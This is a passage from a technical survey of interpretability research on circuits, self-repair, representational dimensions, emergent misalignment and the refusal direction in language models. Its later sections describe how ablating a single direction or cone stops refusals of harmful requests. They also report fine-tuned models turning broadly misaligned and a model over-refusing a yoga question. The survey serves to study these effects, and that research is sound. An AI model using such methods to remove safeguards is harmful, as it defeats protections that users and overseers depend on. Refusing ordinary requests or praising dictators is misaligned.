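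The way a program breaks ties between heads with equal scores can make circuits look alike. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict steps in simple logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The models' top ten heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties, but far less when the choice was random. When they compared connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

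### Training models to have smaller circuits

Training can make a model's circuits smaller, whereas the methods so far varied only the search for circuits in a fixed model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

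They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15 while holding all other nodes at their average activity. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted text equally well. Ablating only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so those nodes were also necessary for doing it well.

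The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP block responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

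One circuit in a sparse model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full sparse model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting new failures in the full model is much better evidence for a circuit than only reproducing the answers it was chosen to reproduce.

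Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed total model size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect the approach to produce frontier models.

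### Small circuits that mislead

The search for the smallest circuit can find mechanisms that the full model doesn't use. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on simple English tasks and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that performed a pointless task, predicting "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing correctly between "he" and "she", was easier and took about ten nodes. But since the search also succeeded on the pointless task, it can succeed on a real one without finding the mechanism the model uses.

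Some of the circuits also behaved differently from the model. Drori used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", and searched for circuits using only pairs of names of opposite gender. A circuit can succeed on these by using either name, for instance by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The full model was right for 81% of same-gender pairs, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Yet many of the 77 circuits that passed the accuracy test in repeated searches failed completely on same-gender pairs.

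Rescaling is one reason why the circuits can be too small. Suppose 100 nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the final vector, which also includes all other activity, has length 200. The model rescales the vector by dividing it by its length, so the reading is 100/200, or 0.5. A circuit that keeps ten of those nodes and removes most of the other activity might leave a vector of length 20, which gives a reading of 10/20, also 0.5. A tenth of the nodes then appears to account for the full reading. When Drori held the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Setting removed nodes to zero instead of their average also usually made the circuits smaller. With averages, even the choice between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes.

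These results are a problem for the search method rather than for sparse training. Gao and colleagues used averages, and their prediction about long lists held in the intact model. But the 16-fold difference in size came from searches that did not hold the scale fixed, so it needs a stricter test. A commenter on Drori's post suggests switching off random or adversarially chosen subsets of the excluded nodes, instead of always removing all of them. A similar test raised the count from six pieces to 150 in the earlier parameter decomposition example.

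### Cheaper ways to concentrate a computation

Researchers have also tried making activations sparse instead of weights. In the model from Korznikov and colleagues, each layer has 8,192 neurons but only eight can be active at a time. The search found circuits with at least 95% faithfulness for 14 of 15 further prompts, with a median size of 12 neurons. The sparse model needed MLP blocks eight times as wide to predict text as well as a dense model. It has only five layers, and each circuit explains a single prediction, so the result may not extend to a whole behaviour. Attention can also be made sparse. According to Barez and colleagues, training can restrict each head to a few tokens with little loss of performance, and Senthil Kumar cites a study in which this made circuits up to 97 times smaller.

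Senthil Kumar's method concentrates one chosen behaviour in an existing model. It removes the least important connections, trains a small set of added weights to restore the original outputs, and repeats. If accuracy falls by more than five percentage points or the model gets more than 5% worse at predicting other text, the method undoes the step. In 30 of 32 cases across four tasks and eight models, the final circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without training gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

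That makes it less certain that the small circuit describes the original model. On the task about who receives an object, the circuit had 24 heads, and earlier research had identified roles for 17 of them. Senthil Kumar regards the circuit as a sufficient part of the original mechanism, not the whole of it. The method could make a behaviour easier to inspect in the modified model, but the size of the new circuit doesn't measure how localized the behaviour was in the original model.

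None of these experiments trained a model to concentrate refusal or deception. To try this, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activity, using only text that involves the behaviour of interest. In early tests on code, they changed one node in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model. The dense model's predictions moved in the expected direction, strongly for quotation marks and more weakly for whether a line should end in a colon.

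## Backup components and self-repair

Ablating parts one at a time can miss a mechanism completely when the model has more than one way to do the same job. Measuring an ablation curve helps because it involves removing parts in groups. But a ranking based on single ablations puts interchangeable parts near the bottom, so the groups may never include them all.

### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose two attention heads can supply the name that completes a sentence, and the output is 1 when the name is supplied and 0 when it isn't. If either head is enough, ablating one has no effect, but ablating both has an effect of 1. If the output needs both heads, ablating either one has an effect of 1. In a third case, each head adds half of the output.

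| How the heads combine | Effect of ablating one | Effect of ablating both | Output with only one kept | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value is the same in every case, as in the earlier example of two interacting parts. Testing necessity and sufficiency separately does distinguish the cases. Each head is sufficient but not necessary in the first row, and necessary but not sufficient in the second.

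Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the three cases OR, AND and ADDER gates. They show that patching contrasting activity into the clean run finds AND gates but not complete OR gates, while patching clean activity into the contrasting run does the reverse. Their method runs both searches. Connections that only the first finds belong to AND gates, those that only the second finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. In GPT-2 small, the OR gates almost always joined parts with the same function, and the AND gates usually joined parts with different functions. The method mislabels some connections in ADDER gates unless the two searches keep about the same number of connections.

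The difference between the two directions can be large. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched single heads in GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Restoring one head in layer 9 to its clean activity raised the right name's lead by 2.58, but replacing that head's activity in the clean run lowered the lead by only 0.29. The head ranks first when heads are restored and twelfth when they are replaced.

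### The Hydra effect

The head in layer 9 belongs to the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Three of the circuit's 26 heads are "name movers", which copy the right name to the output. Another eight are "backup name movers", which Wang and colleagues found by ablating the three name movers together. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured the backups' effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three name movers lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

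*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a much larger model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. It used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays. For each layer, it compared the layer's direct effect on the answer's score with the drop in that score when the layer's output was replaced with output from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, it should have been at least as large, since the replacement also deprives later layers of information.

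They traced the gap to two responses. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

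Compensation can come from another attention layer taking over or from MLP blocks reducing their opposition, and the balance between the two depends on depth. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the changes. Almost all of that came from the MLP blocks, so the paper's strongest result is mostly not a Hydra effect in the literal sense.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still has backups, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes break parts by accident, which would favor networks that have backups, but they did not test this.

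### How much repair, and by what means

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of the expected loss that doesn't happen:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

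Many later-layer heads in several model families showed some repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from one word to the next. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms behind this repair and doubted that any single one could explain all of it.

The first is rescaling. Ablating a head tends to shorten the final vector, and the model then divides by this shorter length, which amplifies everything left in the vector. Suppose the right word has a score of 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and ablation makes the scale 1.02 times larger. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, so the loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other part has done anything differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they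 consider this rough because the ratios are so noisy.

The second mechanism is the relaxed opposition that McGrath and colleagues saw, which Rushing and Nanda traced to individual neurons. In over 40% of cases in Llama-7B, a single one of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the words they examined.

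Relaxed opposition and a true backup can give the same self-repair score. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's score. In one model, a later neuron always cancels 70% of what the head adds, so the total is 0.3, and ablating the head takes it to 0. In another, a later part adds nothing while the head works and 0.7 when it doesn't, so ablating the head takes the total from 1 to 0.7. The loss is 0.3 and the self-repair is 0.7 in both models, but the first has lost the whole behaviour and the second has kept most of it. Joint ablation can tell them apart, because removing the later part as well leaves the loss at 0.3 in the first model and raises it to 1 in the second.

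Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that networks may have real backups because many layers work by checking the current guess and reducing whatever error remains. If a head that normally does a job is missing, the signal that the job needs doing is still there, and a later head can respond to it. This explanation fits the name movers but not every kind of head. Induction heads, for example, didn't seem to be repaired.

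### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent repair is a fixed opposition between parts that exists before any ablation. In the first model above, the neuron contributes −0.7 when the head writes 1, and 0 when an experimenter sets the head to 0. If the experimenter instead sets the head to −1, as patching from a prompt with the opposite answer might do, the neuron contributes +0.7 and seems to have started helping, even though it follows the same rule in all three cases.

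To compare replacement values, they put them all on one scale. Let $a$ be a part's activity on a prompt, $a'$ its activity on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and $m$ the midpoint. Setting the part to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the part as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the value from the other prompt. Suppose a neuron has activity 6 on a true statement and 2 on a false version of it. Zeroing it on the true statement is a dose of −2, well past a full swap. Zeroing it on the false statement is a dose of +2, which makes the neuron's "false" signal twice as strong as normal. Replacing the activity with its average over a balanced set of prompts gives a dose near 0 overall, but the dose can be far from 0 for a particular pair. Replacing it with values from random prompts for the same task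 gives doses near +1 or −1 about equally often, so it either changes almost nothing or reverses the signal.

They tested the idea on true-or-false questions in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to a series of doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, then contributed to the right verdict. If the opposition is fixed, the contribution should follow a straight line:

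$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

The contribution of a part that switches on only after a loss would stay flat and then rise. The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. Of those 68, 52 were "counterweights", which have a negative slope, and 16 were "relays", which pass the signal on. In Qwen2.5-7B, one counterweight's contribution went from −5.7 in the intact model to −1.0 after a full swap. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. This shows a smooth response, though other smooth curves might fit as well. The response levels off past a full swap.

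Two more results support the idea that the opposition was already there. Directions with steeper slopes tended to have weights more closely aligned with what the main neurons write, and the researchers could measure this alignment without running the model. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, probably because swapping a signal needn't shorten the vector the way deleting it does.

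### How far the dose account reaches

The account also covers much of the GPT-2 name circuit. Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose on two name movers and measured the ten known heads in later layers. Seven of the ten heads followed the law, and all of those were counterweights. They included five of the seven backup name movers measured. One counterweight had a slope seven times the next largest. Earlier research had found that this head suppresses words the model is already predicting.

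A straight-line response doesn't show whether a component is a backup, though. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one backup head in layer 10 has an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 once the main heads are gone. If the ablation counts as a full swap, the line is 0.18 − 0.13λ. We can describe the same numbers either as a standing opposition of 0.13 that the ablation removes and then reverses, or as a backup that supplies an extra 0.26 when the main heads fail. A straight-line response is, however, evidence against a hidden switch that nothing in the intact model would reveal.

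Two other backup heads also gained effect once the main heads were gone, but only by 0.10 and 0.07. A fourth head's effect went from −0.36 to +0.24, which fits the description of a counterweight better. Three more had about the same effect with or without the main heads, so they look like ordinary contributors.

The dose experiments covered one main task, measured on a single answer word, and the researchers chose most of the directions for their readable links to words about truth. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out parts that are inactive in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. They conjecture that counterweights also explain why some refusals return after a refusal direction is ablated, but they haven't tested this.

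### Searching for backups

A fully silent backup is a problem for any method that scores parts in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that it can have exactly the same activity, gradient and single-ablation effect as a part that does nothing. Their solution is to remove a set of main parts $S$ and measure how much the effect of each remaining part $u$ grows:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \text{effect}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

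In the GPT-2 name circuit, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Measuring effects only after the removal gave 76%, because it also picked up heads that were already important. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, gave about 40%, so the method wasn't just responding to any damage.

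The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Growth correlated positively with how much each head contributed to repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In tests on eight other models, the heads that the method added to induction circuits outperformed random heads in all eight, but outperformed the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

A reasonable search for backups would go as follows:

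1. Score every part and ablate the top ones. An effect much smaller than their direct contribution suggests compensation.
2. Re-score the remaining parts, add those whose effect has grown most to the ablated set, and repeat until the growth is no larger than after removing matched random sets.
3. Ablate the main parts and the candidates together, and compare the damage with the sum of their separate effects.
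4. Ablate the main parts while holding the candidates at their intact activity. Any extra damage comes from preventing the candidates' response. In GPT-2, doing this to the eight heads with the most growth cost a further 0.90 of the right name's lead.
5. Keep only the main parts, then only the candidates, to see whether either set is sufficient.
6. Repeat with other replacement values, preferably including several doses, and with the final rescaling held fixed.

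Ablating parts together can reveal very large redundancy. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found that on small algorithmic tasks, ablating a group of redundant parts did 14 times the damage that single ablations predicted. But ablating more parts doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The heads outside the circuit raise that lead when the circuit is intact but lower it when the circuit is ablated.

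The table shows what to expect from two parts in each case.

| Relationship | Ablating the main part | Ablating both | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | little damage | far more than the sum | either part is sufficient alone |
| Main part and backup | less damage than its direct effect | much more damage than the main part alone | the backup's effect grows after the removal |
| Main part and counterweight | less damage than its direct effect | about the same as the main part alone | the second part's contribution changes in proportion to the dose |
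| Both necessary | full damage | no more than either alone | the second part has no effect once the first is gone |
| Independent | damage equal to its own share | the sum | neither part's effect changes |

Rescaling can mimic the first three rows even when there is no second part, so the last step of the search holds the rescaling fixed. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed in GPT-2, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero.

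The search also produces two different counts of the parts a behaviour depends on. In GPT-2, three name movers do most of the final copying when the model is intact, but stopping the copying also requires disabling at least some of the backups. A study that reports only the first count will make the behaviour look easier to disable than it is.

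## Counting the dimensions a decision uses

The searches described so far count parts, but a decision can involve thousands of parts and use only one dimension. If 4,000 neurons all rise and fall with how harmful a request is, one number describes them all. Removing any one neuron hardly matters, but removing the direction they share removes the whole signal. Conversely, a decision made by one attention head in GPT-2 small could use dozens of dimensions, because the head can write along 64 independent directions.

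GPT-2's name circuit contains a real example. Its name movers need to know whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, searched for a single direction that carries this information. Swapping the best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 between two prompts gave the expected answer in about 70% of cases. For a direction inside any one attention head of that layer the figure was 0%, and for the two most important heads together it was under 20%. One dimension therefore carries much of the signal, and several heads contribute to it. (The 0% doesn't mean that a head contributes nothing, because this measure counts only answers that flip.)

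### Dimensions that carry variance

The simplest way to count dimensions is to record the activity at one place in the model on many prompts and compute its covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. The matrix's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, or components, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1. The participation ratio then gives an effective dimension of 100/66, or about 1.5. Another common measure is the number of components needed to explain a set share of the variance. Here one component explains 80%, but all three are needed to reach 95%. Because the two measures can differ this much for the same activity, it helps to report both, as *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) does.

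Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured the participation ratio in 12-layer models whose residual stream has 768 coordinates. The ratio fell to about ten in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer.

Several things can distort these counts. The average activity can dominate the result unless researchers subtract it first. The number of prompts also limits the count, because $N$ samples can't show more than $N - 1$ dimensions, as *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out. A few coordinates with huge values can also hide the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activity of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with such outliers, one or two components can hold 50% to 90% of the variance, whereas models like Llama need hundreds. A lower count for Qwen therefore doesn't mean that it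 makes its decisions in a simpler way.

A more basic problem is that the variance includes everything that differs between the prompts. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that ten components account for 60% to 70% of the variance in activity from misaligned responses, and concludes that misalignment is low-dimensional. But those responses also differ in topic and wording, and harmless responses might give a similar figure. Computing the covariance of differences between matched prompts would remove much of this unrelated variation.

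### Dimensions that can be decoded

To count only the dimensions that carry information about a concept, researchers can train a linear classifier to detect it, remove the classifier's direction, and train another on what remains. With $w$ as the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, each removal is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot w)\,w$$

Researchers can count the dimensions that encode a property by training a linear classifier to predict it from the model's vectors, removing the direction the classifier uses, and repeating until a new classifier does no better than chance. The count is the number of classifiers that beat chance. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied this method to the sound property that determines whether a word takes "a" or "an". In all three models tested, the second linear classifier did no better than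 chance, and neither did a nonlinear one, so the property seems to take up one dimension of the token vectors.

A higher count is harder to interpret. Suppose a request is harmful when a signal $s$ is above 0. Unit A holds $s$, and unit B holds $s + t$, where $t$ is an unrelated signal. Both signals follow a bell curve and vary equally. The first classifier reads A and is always right. After A's direction is removed, a second classifier can still use B and is right 75% of the time, so the count is two even though later layers read only A.

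The same activity can also be described by A and B − A, which are $s$ and $t$. This keeps all the information, but the second classifier has only $t$ to work with, so the count falls to one. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a change of coordinates can alter the count like this even when a single one-dimensional edit could remove the concept in either description. In the example, subtracting A's value from both units is such an edit, and it leaves 0 and $t$. The paper also reports simulations with a concept whose true number of dimensions was known, where one round of removal could take out more than one direction. All 20 runs stopped after one round in the original coordinates, but all 20 went through at least two rounds in each of five altered versions.

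Unused copies can inflate the variance counts even more. Suppose there are ten units like B, each adding its own unrelated signal to $s$, and later layers still read only A. The methods then give very different answers:

| Method | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Components needed for 95% of the variance | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 2.9 |
| Repeated projection | 2 |
| Smallest subspace whose replacement changes the decision | 1 |

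Exact copies wouldn't have this effect, because they would all vary along the same line.

### Dimensions that matter causally

The last row of the table requires an intervention. Distributed alignment search, the usual method, looks for $k$ perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $V$, and replaces only the activity along them. With $h_1$ as the activity on one prompt and $h_2$ as the activity on another, the new activity is

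$$h_1' = h_1 + VV^\top(h_2 - h_1)$$

Gradient descent adjusts $V$ until the output changes as it should if the model had taken the concept's value from the second prompt. Interchange accuracy is the share of new prompt pairs on which this works. Researchers can repeat the search with larger $k$ until the accuracy stops rising, or use the version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which also learns $k$.

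*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested how well subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions capture whether a model's answer is correct. The best size was between one and five dimensions in all five models, and a single dimension scored within 0.011 of the best. But the paper made its swaps in stored activity and used a separate classifier to judge them, so the result shows what that classifier uses, which might differ from what the language models use.

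Learned sizes can also be much too large. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched for the subspace that holds the carry in an arithmetic problem. In two versions of a model, the learned subspace took up about 2,100 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, although a carry of 0 or 1 needs only one in principle. The model may spread the carry that widely, but the search may also have included many dimensions that the swap didn't need. A learned size is best treated as an upper limit unless smaller subspaces fail.

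### Swaps that activate dormant pathways

A successful swap doesn't prove that the model normally uses the subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show why with a small network. It takes a number $x$, sets three hidden units to $x$, 0 and $x$, and outputs

$$0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$$

Normally only the third unit carries the signal, because the output ignores the first unit and the second is always 0. Yet swapping activity along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units, also changes the output to match the other input. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) for $x = 1$ and (5, 0, 5) for $x = 5$. Swapping from the second run into the first adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. The first unit differs between the two runs, and the swap moves some of that difference into the second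 unit, which is never active in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction carrying the names' order in the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier research had found contributes little to the task. Swapping the best direction cut the right name's lead by 46.7%. After they removed the component of the direction that the block's output weights don't pass on, the cut was only 13.5%, and swapping the whole block's activity slightly increased the lead. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Swapping it cut the lead by 140.7%, compared with 127.5% without the component that the name movers don't read and 123.6% for the whole stream. A cut above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the purpose of the swap. They also found an effective direction in the MLP block after replacing its weights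 with random ones, so a successful search is weak evidence about what the model learned.

Wu and colleagues object that this test can reject a correct direction. In the small network, they removed the ignored component from the third unit's direction, and the swap then moved the output from 1 to only 1.8. But this result depends on leaving the direction shortened. If we restore its length to 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

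Their objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. Swapping the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts can share a signal, so a part is still important if swapping it removes half of the lead. The two groups agree about the direction in the residual stream and disagree mainly about whether to call the MLP result an illusion or a fact about the network's geometry. The label matters little for counting dimensions, because a direction that affects the answer only during a swap shouldn't count as one the decision normally uses.

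Other methods have this problem too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common kinds of intervention produce activity unlike anything the model produces on its own. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. Penalizing unnatural activity during the search reduced the problem in a seven-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy.

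A causal direction may not be unique. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of activation space has no effect on the output, so many different vectors change behaviour in the same way. Finding several directions that work is therefore not evidence that the decision uses several dimensions. A better count comes from removing the part of each direction that has no effect on later layers, then checking whether the directions still differ.

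### The rank of a weight change

Researchers can also count the dimensions of a weight change that produces a behaviour. A rank-1 change reads one direction and writes along another, like a single piece in parameter decomposition, and a rank-$r$ change is a sum of $r$ such pieces. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, fixes the maximum rank of each change in advance.

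The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. For example, models trained on code with hidden security flaws have praised dictators in answers to unrelated questions. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), work by Turner and colleagues and by Soligo and colleagues in 2025 showed that a rank-1 change to the weights can be enough to cause this. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the behaviour this way in Qwen2.5-14B in *An Emergent Mirage*. Turner and colleagues had linked the onset of misalignment to an abrupt turn in the direction of the weight change. But when Rao and colleagues alternated between bad and good training data, the turn didn't consistently accompany the onset.

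A higher rank can make emergent misalignment rarer. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and asked it unrelated questions. The share of misaligned responses was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Training all the weights gave about 0.3%. They suggest that a low-rank change has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so training strengthens a "persona" the model already has. The pattern didn't appear in the 7B and 14B models, where misalignment was about 2% or less at every rank.

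Training on bad medical advice gave a different result. Updating all the weights made about 22% of responses misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest $R$ pieces of the weight change, misalignment returned gradually as $R$ rose, so many pieces contributed. Broad misalignment can therefore come from a low-rank change or a high-rank one. The smallest rank that can cause a behaviour is only a minimum, and another model with the same behaviour may have changed in many more dimensions.

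Rank also doesn't show how many dimensions of activity the behaviour uses, because later layers can turn one added direction into many changes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured activity in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same responses after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The main differences in activity gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, such as medicine and code. Before any harmful training, these subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

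Removing this persona subspace from the model's activity throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned responses from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. However, it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice itself, so the subspace isn't specific to broad misalignment. Removing it only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment. A subspace can thus be necessary for a behaviour to form but carry only part of it afterwards. (The random subspace probably also carried less activity, which makes it a weak control.)

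Drake and Eberstadt found less overlap between the personas from different training data. The directions for financial and sports advice had a cosine similarity of 0.57, but this fell to 0.04 after they corrected for activity varying much more along some directions than others. The highest corrected value for any pair was 0.27, between code and medical advice. Nadaf's comparison with random subspaces doesn't make this correction, so it may overstate how much the subjects share. Both results are compatible with a partly shared subspace of several dimensions, but neither supports a single universal direction for misalignment.

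Counting attention heads is another way to measure how localized emergent misalignment is. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved activity towards a misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for every copy. Restoring each copy's top five heads to their original outputs reduced misaligned responses from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for financial advice and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Restoring random sets of heads from the same layers had little effect. The top five heads therefore account for most of the misalignment in the financial and sports copies, but not all of it in any copy. The test used only nine prompts and left out the MLP blocks.

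## How localized refusal is

Refusal looks highly localized when researchers count directions, less so when they count weights, and distributed when they count attention heads. In the open models studied so far, one direction usually has a large influence on whether the model declines a harmful request. But other directions can have the same effect, and models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm.

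### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activity on 128 harmless requests from the average on 128 harmful ones. They computed this difference at many layers and tokens, then chose the one with the strongest effect on refusal in separate prompts and the fewest side effects.

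The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, and ablating the direction sharply reduced those refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Sufficient" is a weaker claim here than for circuits, because the rest of the model was still working when they added the direction. They ablated the direction at every layer and token at once, so the result localizes refusal to a line in activation space but not to a place in the network. In OLMo-3, many heads write onto that line, and Reblitz-Richardson found that none of the top ten simply copies a signal for harm.

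The original experiments were in English, as *Minionese* (2026) points out, though later work has found similar directions in other languages. Finding one effective direction also doesn't rule out others.

### Several directions with the same effect

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for other directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. A direction qualified if adding it made refusal more likely and ablating it stopped refusals without changing replies to harmless requests much. They then looked for whole cones of such directions. With $b_1, \dots, b_n$ as perpendicular directions, a cone contains every combination

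$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

except zero. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. However, as the number of dimensions rose, more of the 256 directions they sampled from each cone worked poorly. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four.

This need not contradict the single-direction result, because a model can have a cone of effective directions even if its decision depends on only one. In the earlier example with two neurons, the harm direction is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the model refuses when the reading along that direction exceeds 0.7. Setting either neuron to zero lowers a harmful request's reading from 1 to below 0.7, which stops the refusal. Adding 2 to either neuron on a harmless request raises the reading to at least 1.2, which causes a refusal. The same is true of every direction between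 the two neurons' axes, so the axes span a two-dimensional refusal cone.

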